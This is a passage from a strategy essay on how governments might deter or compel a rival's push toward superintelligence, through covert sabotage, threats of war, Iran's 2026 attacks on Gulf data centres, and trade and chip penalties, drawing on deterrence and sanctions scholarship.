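But sabotage deters a government only if the government expects it before deciding to dash. A government that does not know about the sabotage will blame its failures on bad luck or bad engineering. That might lower its estimate of its chance of success from 50% to 30%, which still leaves the dash worth 25, so it would hire better engineers and carry on. The attacker has used brute force, in Schelling's sense, but has deterred nobody. Enough failures might eventually discourage the government, but it would have concluded that the technology was difficult, and might try again after a breakthrough.

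If the victim knows that someone sabotaged it but not who, it can still expect further attacks, so deterrence is possible. But it may not know what it did to provoke the attack or what would make the attacks stop. Rivals could partly solve this by announcing in advance that they would sabotage an intelligence recursion, and later denying responsibility for any particular attack.

Anonymity also makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, and therefore more believable as a threat. If retaliation would do 100 units of damage to the saboteur and the victim has a 30% chance of identifying it, the expected damage is 30. Cyberattacks on a data centre's power and cooling leave less evidence of who acted than missiles do, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. But few states could sabotage an American dash, and Washington would suspect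 China first. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the circumstances of a nuclear crisis also leave few suspects, and warn that blaming the wrong country could be disastrous. Wildeford and Delaney think AI could make this mistake more likely by imitating another country's code and communications.

According to the abstract of Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, problems of attribution do not strongly hinder denial by defence, which partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. A well-defended network frustrates intruders whoever they are. Sabotage is also a form of denial, but somebody has to decide to carry it out each time. A government that doubts anyone would dare has little reason to expect sabotage, unless past sabotage or an open threat has changed its mind.

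Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage might blame a rival for a fault in its own software. Such mistakes would help a threatener with no real capability, as in the bluffing case in Gartzke and Lindsay's table, but they would also expose the threatener to retaliation for sabotage it had not carried out.

### What AI does to hidden capabilities

Hidden access can last a long time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) mentions a group called Weaver Ant that stayed inside an Asian telecoms company for more than four years. Defenders with AI systems that search for flaws and write fixes should be able to find such access sooner. The effect depends on how much the monthly chance of discovery rises:

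| Monthly chance of finding each way in | Average life | Chance that it lasts a year | Chance that at least one of five lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | 78% | over 99% |
| 10% | 10 months | 28% | 81% |
| 30% | 3 months | 1% | 7% |

These rates are invented, and the last column assumes that finding one way in does not help the defender find the others. An AI that had learned to recognise one would probably find the others more easily.

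Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has not yet closed off this kind of access. Black Lotus Labs confirmed that Volt Typhoon had used at least four zero-days through Silent Train, and two of them, in network management products from Cisco and VeloCloud, have catalogue numbers from 2026. A capable state could therefore still find flaws that the products' makers had missed. Faster discovery also does not solve the problem Healey describes, that organisations are slow to install existing fixes, though a frontier laboratory could probably install them faster than most.

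Attackers can also use AI to find new flaws, so they may have as many ways in even if each flaw lasts less time. Much would depend on whose AI was better. If the state making the dash had a large lead, it might secure its own project faster than its rivals could find new weaknesses, and their threats of covert sabotage would then weaken as the dash progressed. Because their access might be gone within months, the rivals would also have less reason to hold it in reserve as a threat and more reason to use it while it still worked.

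## Threatening conventional or nuclear retaliation

Missiles, warships and nuclear weapons don't have to be kept secret, so a state can openly threaten to use them against a rival's ports, army or cities if the rival rushes to build superintelligence. The rival will know that the weapons work, but it may still doubt that anyone would start a war over an AI project. This is deterrence by punishment, since bombing a port would not stop a training run.

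### Answering an AI project with another kind of weapon

Strategists call this cross-domain deterrence, which means deterring an act in one field with a threat in another. President Kennedy used it in 1962, before the term existed, when he answered Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, who edited the main collection on the subject, *Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2019), stress that weapons differ politically as well as physically, so a government cannot simply substitute one for another. Warships can go almost anywhere, for example, but they show less commitment than troops stationed on the spot because they can leave.

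When states respond in kind, such as by expelling diplomats after a rival expels theirs, both sides can see whether the response is proportionate. A government has no similar way to judge how much military force would be a proportionate response to a training run. If the response is too mild, the rival may tolerate it and continue. If it is too harsh, the rival may feel entitled to strike back. The UN Charter normally entitles a state to use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. Building a model is not an armed attack, so the threatening state would struggle to win support from other countries.

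The rival may also misread the response. If China sank an American supply ship because of a training run in Texas, the United States might conclude that China was about to invade Taiwan. Attacking the data centre would make the reason clearer, but Delaney warns that the rival could see even this as more escalatory than the attacker intended, because AI is closely tied to economic and military power. In *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011), Vincent Manzo described a similar problem with satellites and computer networks, arguing that rivals had no shared idea of how serious an attack on them was. A state could reduce the confusion by announcing in advance what it would do and why, though that would not make the response more proportionate.

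### When an AI project might be worth a war

A government that threatens war has to consider whether it would be better off carrying out the threat. Suppose it would lose 20 by bombing a rival's naval bases, with a 10% chance of setting off a nuclear war in which it would lose another 2,000. Its expected loss is 220. Suppose also that the bombing has a 60% chance of frightening the rival into abandoning its dash.

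| What the government expects if the dash continues | Expected loss | Loss the bombing would avert | Worth 220? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gradual technical lead, certain to cost it 50 | 50 | 30 | No |
| A 10% chance of subjugation, which would cost it 1,000 | 100 | 60 | No |
| A 50% chance of subjugation | 500 | 300 | Yes |

The argument that extreme threats are credible depends on the last row. Delaney thinks that most countries value their own sovereignty above everything else, and that China would take large risks to keep its sovereignty if it expected an American superintelligence to end it. North Korea's government deters invasion in much the same way. But a government that expects to fall a few years behind, with its territory and institutions intact, is in the first row, and states have put up with being technologically behind for most of history.

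Timing also makes a threat of retaliation harder to believe. The threat is least believable early in a rival's dash, when the rival could comply most easily, because the danger is still only a prediction and the project looks much like ordinary AI development. Near the end, the danger may be obvious, but the threatener may be about to lose its ability to retaliate.

A deliberate nuclear attack is not worthwhile in any row, because its cost of 2,000 exceeds even the cost of certain subjugation. The government can still threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war without anyone choosing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is more believable than a promise to launch, but the government making the threat has to run the same risk as its rival.

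The most severe attacks on Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions are small nuclear strikes on AI facilities and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would wreck electronics and the power grid across the continent. He thinks this explosion could set back AI development by years. Both attacks are partly denial because they would stop the project. But the high-altitude explosion would also destroy much that has nothing to do with AI, and the United States would probably treat it as the start of a nuclear war. It is the most effective form of denial on his list, but he considers it the least likely.

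### The same fear on both sides

If bombing and the risk of nuclear war would hurt the dashing government as much as they would hurt the threatener, the threatened harm is 220. With the prize of 100 used earlier, and punishment that falls on any attempt, the dash stops being worthwhile when the government sees about a 20% chance that the threatener will act. The threat can therefore deter the government even if it thinks the threatener probably won't act.

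That changes if the dashing government also fears subjugation. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that another state will reach superintelligence if it doesn't, and counts this as a loss of 1,000. Success is then worth 400, and the threat has to be about 89% believable to deter it. The belief that whoever loses the race loses everything makes a threat of war credible, but it also makes the threat less effective if both governments hold it.

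An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this reasoning further and concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each considers losing its sovereignty worse than a high chance of catastrophe. The essay is about catastrophe from unsafe AI rather than war, but a government that would accept a high chance of extinction would presumably also accept a risk of war.

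However, the essay doesn't show that ignoring the risk is rational. It reasons that everyone shares the danger of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, but a government that destroys itself is no better off if its rivals die too. A government should ignore the risk only if it thinks holding back is nearly as bad as destroying itself, which depends on how likely its rival is to dash.

Delaney gives reasons to think the United States, at least, would be more cautious. The American public cares little about a decisive advantage and would care a great deal about nuclear war, and Washington could achieve most of its aims even if China remained a great power. He adds that hawks might still prevail because giving way would look weak. If China could convince Washington that it would not dash, cutting the 30% chance to 5%, the threat would need to be only about 32% believable, so a promise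 of restraint would do more for deterrence than a larger arsenal.

### Whether ambiguity helps

A government that doesn't want to commit to war can leave its intentions vague. Delaney gives the example of Russia's flights near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nothing would happen.

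States have threatened retaliation before to deter the use of weapons of mass destruction. In January 1991, before the Gulf War, the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq of terrible consequences if it used chemical weapons, and Iraq did not use them. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, although President Bush had already decided against it. Historians disagree about whether the warning restrained Iraq. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), worried that such hints are dangerous even when they work, because a president whose hint failed would feel more pressure to use nuclear weapons to protect his credibility.

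Baker specified the forbidden act but left the response vague. In an AI dash, the forbidden act might be vague too, since the United States could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Each step without a response would also make the threat less believable. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that China really has a red line, in which case each step has a 10% chance of provoking a response. After ten steps without a response, Washington should think there is only a 26% chance that the red line exists.

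China might start with a weaker reputation than that. Delaney notes that it has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff. Escalating gradually would show Washington that China was serious and roughly where its red line was, which a vague warning cannot do.

### The record of nuclear threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others, using more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and threats by other states about 32%. Nuclear states were still no more likely to succeed after Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other differences between the cases and for the possibility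 that nuclear states choose different disputes.

Their explanation is that coercive threats work best when the threatener could take what it demands, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear threats meet neither condition. This applies fairly directly to AI, since a nuclear strike can't seize a rival's model and would harm the attacker far more than losing a technical lead would.

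Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same year, reached a more favourable conclusion. He studied only crises between nuclear states, comparing 52 pairs of opponents, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He also found some support for the view that the state with more at stake tends to win. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) had found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against non-nuclear opponents.

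Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Sechser and Fuhrmann include every threat of force by a nuclear state, and most of these never mentioned nuclear weapons. They also miss cases where a country gave way before its rival made a formal demand, though they try to adjust for this. Kroenig's 52 pairings come from only about 20 crises, so they are not independent evidence. Even if his findings are right, China would not benefit much, because the United States has several times as many warheads.

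Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence also concerns demands for change. A warning not to start a dash for superintelligence is deterrence, and they accept that nuclear weapons may be useful for that. But AI laboratories are already working toward superintelligence, so a demand to stop them would be much closer to the cases they studied.

A Soviet threat against China in 1969 is a closer parallel to threatening an AI project than most Cold War episodes. During fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China agreed to border talks that October but kept building nuclear weapons. The threat may have helped persuade Beijing to discuss the border, which it could do safely, but it did not persuade Beijing to give up the programme that would protect it from such threats in future. A government might consider superintelligence equally indispensable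 if it expected its rivals to build it.

### Iran's threats against data centres in the Gulf

In the Gulf in 2026, Iran threatened AI projects to stop a war, the reverse of the usual scenario, in which a state threatens war to stop an AI project.

The United States and Israel launched a surprise offensive against Iran on 28 February, according to Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos"* (2026). Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a giant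 cloud company. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails, but the drones put two of the three Emirati zones out of action. Several banks and a ride-hailing service had disruptions.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS did work there for the American military. If so, the attack was partly an attempt to weaken the American war effort. It probably had little effect on that effort, since an Air Force contractor told reporters that classified government work stays in the United States.

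By September, Amazon still had not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates after the strikes, and it had run out of ways to recover data that Bahrain customers had not moved elsewhere, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the Associated Press had described the disruption in the first days as localised and limited.

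In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies that they might attack, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI firm G42. They also warned employees of such companies to leave their workplaces, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On 3 April they released a video about Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Iran had not singled out the site by name before, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In the video, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised "complete and utter annihilation" of regional companies with American shareholders if the United States kept threatening Iranian infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre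 in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The video also showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not publicly known, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the video seriously because Iran had already struck commercial data centres. Help Net Security notes, however, that the attack on Stargate did not happen. A second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged in April, around the time of a ceasefire. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it collapsed within days, and fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear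 power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and the AWS region was already offline.

The threats grew broader in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities if intense fighting returned, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure* reports that he told Iran's Press TV that these sites were not yet on the target list, and put their value at more than $2 trillion. That figure is hard to check. EnterpriseAM puts the major AI building projects in the Gulf at more than $100 billion. Rezaei also threatened, in a CNN interview, the data centres that American companies are building in the region,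 and predicted a crash worse than 1929's if the war resumed, according to 1news.az's *Iran threatens strikes on US data centers under construction in the region*.

These are threats of punishment, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing advanced AI. Under the April warning, OpenAI could finish Stargate and train any model it liked there if the United States left Iran's power plants alone. Iran threatened the data centre because it was expensive, exposed and American. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, describes the targeting of data centres as part of a wider strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain, which also includes attacks on refineries and tourist attractions.

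A warning on 19 October came closer to denial because it was meant to make third parties withhold inputs from AI firms. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that helped invasions, and announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those that did. But he objected to what the firms did for the American military rather than to how capable their models might become.

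It is hard to tell whether any of this deterred Washington. Trump had drawn back from new attacks on Iran seven times in four months, according to Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*. But Iran was also threatening oil facilities and attacking shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Brent crude had reached $113 a barrel, so worry about petrol prices alone could have made him hesitate. The data centres also belonged partly to the Emirates and to private investors, who would bear much of the loss but did not decide whether to bomb Iran.

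Iran had advantages that a state facing a dash would lack. It was already at war, so it did not have to convince anyone that it would fight. An adviser to Ghalibaf described a further attack as an "existential threat", to which Iran would respond with "no red lines". Rezaei could also present his targets as a fair exchange, arguing that the infrastructure behind attacks on Iran's economy should not be immune from attack. A state that threatened to bomb a port because of a training run could not claim a similar match between the target and the provocation.

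The threats have made building in the Gulf more expensive without stopping it. EnterpriseAM reports sharply higher insurance costs and more cautious boards, but no broad halt to construction, and Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. The Emirates are considering splitting most of their planned 5-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites, some of them underground or inside mountains and protected by interceptors. Iran could then destroy less in any one attack, so threatening a single site would give it less leverage. The computing power would also be harder to reach for a state whose actual aim was to stop an AI project there.

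## Threatening trade, technology and financial penalties

Governments often impose tariffs and export bans on countries they would not attack, so a threat of trade penalties is more believable than a threat of war. A state could use such a threat against an AI project by making something its rival values depend on restraint in AI, which strategists call economic linkage. China might warn that it would stop selling gallium, a metal used in chips, if American companies handed AI research over to AI systems. The United States might warn that it would shut Chinese banks out of dollar payments, or Chinese researchers out of American universities, if Beijing began a dash for more powerful AI.

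### Penalties and embargoes

MIRI classes economic sanctions as punishment, but a ban on sales can also be denial of inputs. Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, sorts economic pressure by its purpose:

| Kind of pressure | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanction | Hurt the economy until the government changes a political decision | Threatening a tariff on all Chinese goods if Beijing dashes |
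| Trade war | Get better terms of trade | Using a tariff to make China buy more soybeans |
| Economic warfare | Shrink an enemy's economy so that it can afford fewer weapons | Blockading its ports in wartime |
| Strategic embargo | Keep particular goods out of an enemy's armed forces | Refusing to sell it advanced chips |

Pape does not count a strategic embargo as coercion, because the state withholds the goods whatever its rival does. American chip controls are mostly strategic embargoes. In practice, a chip control counts as coercion if the rival would get the chips back by showing restraint.

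Unlike an embargo already in force, a threatened penalty lets the rival keep buying until the penalty takes effect. A government planning a dash would use that time to stockpile.

### How often sanctions work

The most widely cited evidence comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 in which countries used or threatened sanctions for foreign policy goals. Hufbauer and colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more out of 16 as a success. A case could therefore count as a success if the country achieved part of its goal and the sanctions made a modest contribution.

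By this measure, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time. They did best at modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner (51%), and worse at major changes of policy (30%). They succeeded 46% of the time against friends and 19% against adversaries. Giving up a dash would be a major change of policy, and the governments most worth deterring are adversaries. No attempt to make an adversary change a major policy succeeded, leaving aside efforts to weaken its armed forces, which Hufbauer and colleagues counted separately.

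These smaller groups contain few cases, so the exact percentages mean little. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data from an earlier edition and found that most of the relationships behind its policy advice were statistically insignificant. Regressions in the 2007 edition also did not support several of these relationships, but did support the importance of the goal's difficulty, the target's relations with the sanctioning country and the economic cost.

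Pape thought that even 34% was far too high. The 1990 edition claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and he re-examined all 40. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome | 18 |
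| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions worked | 5 |

Pape counts five successes in 115 cases, or about 4%. Rhodesia illustrates his disagreement with Hufbauer and colleagues. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on its white minority government in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979, so Hufbauer and colleagues counted it as a success. Pape credits the guerrillas, who gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid in the mid-1970s, after ten years in which sanctions had barely affected the economy. Some of his other verdicts are easier to dispute. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, although many historians give more weight to American financial pressure on the pound.

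Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, challenged the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagreed partly because Pape measured what sanctions achieve by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues also gave them credit for contributing to a result. Hufbauer's measure would be more relevant to a state that threatened trade penalties together with sabotage, but a state relying on trade penalties alone should expect a figure closer to Pape's.

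### Threats that never have to be carried out

Both counts may miss the most successful threats. Suppose 100 governments consider starting a forbidden weapons programme, and the threat of sanctions persuades 80 of them not to. The other 20, which want the weapon most, go ahead, and sanctions stop only 2 of them. A study of the sanctions imposed would give a success rate of 10%, although the policy had prevented or stopped 82 programmes.

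In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the American threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began regularly sanctioning countries that sought nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) found that these sanctions did not halt programmes already under way but did deter countries from starting new ones. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

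The Non-Proliferation Treaty spread during the same period, among other changes, so the decline alone would be weak evidence. But Miller also found that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found his evidence convincing.

According to the profile, South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started. Pape had counted Taiwan as a sanctions failure because it kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Both could be right, since a round of sanctions may fail while a country's dependence on the sanctioning state eventually leads it to give up its programme.

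This is the best evidence that economic threats could prevent a dash, but it applies only partly to the United States and China. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection against dangerous neighbours, whereas the United States and China depend on each other for goods but not for security. The threats Miller describes were also credible because Congress had written them into law, and no law sets a penalty for an intelligence recursion.

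Assurance is difficult too. A contributor to another ISSF review noted that Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon a predecessor's commitments. A government that gave up an AI dash in return for open markets would worry that a later president might close them.

### Minerals, tariffs and chips, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, so American buyers had few alternatives. In April 2025 Trump announced worldwide tariffs, and China restricted exports of seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It widened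 those controls in October and added industrial diamonds and battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China suspended the minerals ban and the October controls for a year. The United States gave tariff relief and suspended two of its own measures, one against China's maritime industry and one extending export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Both sides have since renewed these suspensions, which Ma (2026) lists in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

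China's threat worked, at least for a while. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the mineral controls helped make Washington back down. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that American dependence on Chinese minerals exposed the limits of a strategy of denying China technology. Still, Pape would probably have called most of this a trade war and left it out of his count, because the two governments were mainly bargaining over trade.

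The truce did not settle much. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). American officials also complained about slow rare earth deliveries. The two governments still agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

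In November Washington tested the Chinese threat by restricting the rental of AI chips abroad, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban until late January. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing needed to hold off on rare earth controls and preserve its relationship with Trump. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

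The threat of a minerals ban therefore did not deter the chip rule, though it may have softened American policy. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him saying he did not want to insult China just before the visit.

AI development does not seem to have been part of the bargain. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China on the condition that it receive a quarter share of the proceeds, as CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) notes. The leaders discussed the dangers of AI separately. In September they set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observes that neither China's account of the Shenzhen meeting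 nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips.

None of these reports describes either government offering lower tariffs or more minerals in return for slower AI research. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump has signalled that he does not want to slow it down, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. China's first minerals ban was retaliation for chip controls. If it had ended those controls, China would have had more computing power and a better chance of completing a dash.

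The bargaining also used up some of the leverage that a threat against a dash would need. If the United States expects to lose Chinese gallium over tariffs anyway, threatening to withhold it won't deter the country from letting its laboratories automate their research. China would have to reserve some penalty for AI and not use it in any other dispute.

### Why the penalties may be too small and too slow

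Pape reproduces Hufbauer and colleagues' estimates of what sanctions cost the target in their 40 claimed successes. The loss was less than 2% of national output in 28 of them and more than 5% in only six.

Suppose a government values superintelligence at one year of national output, a modest figure for something that might bring a decisive advantage. With the odds used earlier, deterring the dash would take an expected penalty of 45% of a year's output, imposed whether or not the attempt succeeded. Sanctions that cost 5% of output a year would need nine years to do that much harm. If success let the government escape them after the first year, while failure left it under sanctions for all nine, the expected cost would be only 25% of a year's output, and the dash would still be worthwhile.

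Sanctions also take effect slowly. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that history suggested it would take one to two years. If an intelligence recursion took only months, the project would finish before sanctions worked. Financial penalties can take effect faster. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia went on fighting.

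Governments can also prepare for these penalties. Since the minerals ban, American officials have urged other large economies to find suppliers outside China. Pape points out that modern states are good at finding substitutes, that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and that leaders can shift the burden onto their opponents.

Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, but this is less of an obstacle than it is for war. In the earlier example, a government that saw an even chance of subjugation expected to lose 500. If an embargo meant a loss of 20 for the government and had only a 5% chance of stopping the dash, it would avert an expected loss of 25, so the government would still impose it. The rival could fully believe the threat and still go ahead, because the threat would have only a 5% chance of changing its mind.

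The embargo might not hold either. A country with a large lead in AI would have medicines, software and weapons that nobody else could supply, so other countries would be tempted to keep trading with it.

### Firms, suppliers and third countries

Private companies are easier to deter than governments because they count only their own profits. In the model, if a company values success at 20 instead of 100, the dash is worth 5 to it, so an expected penalty of just over 5 would deter it. China already has tools aimed at individual companies. It has suspended, but not abolished, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity" list.

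A penalty on a company has to threaten something the company cares about, and China's market matters less to some American firms than it used to. Nvidia's sales of data centre chips there, for example, are now a tiny part of its revenue. A government that wanted the company to push ahead could also compensate it, since the government would gain much more than it paid. So penalties on firms are most useful when a company is pushing ahead without strong government backing.

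Companies under pressure also lobby their own governments. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) expected American technology executives to press for more leniency for their companies in China. JPMorganChase describes AI firms arguing in Washington that export and investment restrictions cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. So far this lobbying has favoured more trade, but a firm that stood to lose a large market over an intelligence recursion might lobby for caution instead.

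Suppliers have even less to gain from someone else's rush to build advanced AI. A bank, a chip toolmaker or a country hosting data centres could lose access to a major market by helping, and the project would be harder to complete without them. But many suppliers belong to friendly countries, which makes penalties harder to impose. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996 threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil, but the United States waived the penalties for European firms, and Iran kept its access to Western money and oilfield technology.

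These threats would probably work best against third countries considering a dash of their own. Most would depend on the United States or China for chips, finance or protection, as the countries in Miller's study depended on Washington. They could also expect both powers to object, which would leave them few other suppliers. Among sanctions with major goals, Hufbauer and colleagues found more international cooperation in the successful cases.

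Between the two leading powers, the United States and China, a small penalty might be more useful as a warning. Pape notes that states sometimes suspend part of their trade to signal that worse will follow, and a tariff would be a safer first step than a cyberattack. But the two countries already impose tariffs on each other over factories, farm goods and shipping, so the state making the threat would have to say plainly that the new tariff was about AI and explain what would end it.

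## Compelling a rival to halt a project already under way

A government that learns of a rival's AI project when it is already under way is too late to deter it and has to make the rival stop. Thomas Schelling thought this was usually harder than deterrence. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he introduced the word "compellence" for using threats to make an opponent do something. This includes making an opponent stop, since stopping is something the opponent must choose to do.

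A state that deters can announce its red line and wait, perhaps for decades. If nothing happens, the threat has worked. A state that compels has to create the pressure itself, often by starting to hurt the opponent and offering to stop when he complies. It then has to bear the strain of its own campaign until he does. It also has to set a time limit because, as Schelling wrote, "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes." If the deadline is too soon, the opponent can't comply in time, and if it is too far off, he can carry on as before.

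Complying is also more humiliating than heeding a warning not to start. A government that drops a plan because of a warning can claim it never had one, but dismantling something under threat is a visible surrender, and other countries may conclude that they can push that government around too. The government may also wonder how much it has to give up, since a demand to go back is less clear about how far to go than a demand to stay put.

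In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's blockade stopped Soviet ships from bringing more missiles to Cuba, but Soviet crews kept working on the ones already there. To get those removed, Kennedy had to threaten an attack, and his brother told the Soviet ambassador that Washington needed an answer by the next day. Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

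### Whether a threat to a running project deters or compels

In late 2026 the leading laboratories are already working toward superintelligence, so a foreign government could be making either kind of threat, depending on its demand:

| Demand | What the rival has to do | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Never let AI systems run AI research by themselves | Nothing, if it hasn't done so yet | Deterrence |
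| Stop the current training run | Shut down work in progress | Compellence |
| Return to last year's pace of research | Take tools away from its researchers | Compellence |
| Delete the finished model | Give up something it already has | Compellence |

Alexander George, who studied coercive diplomacy, thought it was easier to persuade an opponent to stop short of a goal than to give up what he had already achieved. By that reasoning, the hardest demand to win is that a rival delete a model it has already trained. That demand is also the hardest to check, because the rival could keep a copy.

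Continuous progress can turn deterrence into compellence without either government changing its policy. Suppose China had warned in the summer of 2026 that it would retaliate if AI doubled the pace of American AI development. By Anthropic's account to its investors, it met a similar condition in November. From then on, Washington could have complied only by making Anthropic slow down. Dario Amodei's latest essay calls for a legal speed limit on AI systems building their own successors, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Enforcing such a limit would deter a company still below it but compel one already above it.

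Schelling thought that the difference between deterring and compelling may similarly disappear in war once armies are fighting over land, because there is no longer a settled position to return to. A threatener can avoid some of this problem by drawing its line well ahead of the rival's current position, but a fast-moving rival will soon reach it. A line that a laboratory will cross in six months gives the threatener six months of deterrence, during which the rival has to hear the threat, believe it and change its plans.

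### How often demands succeed

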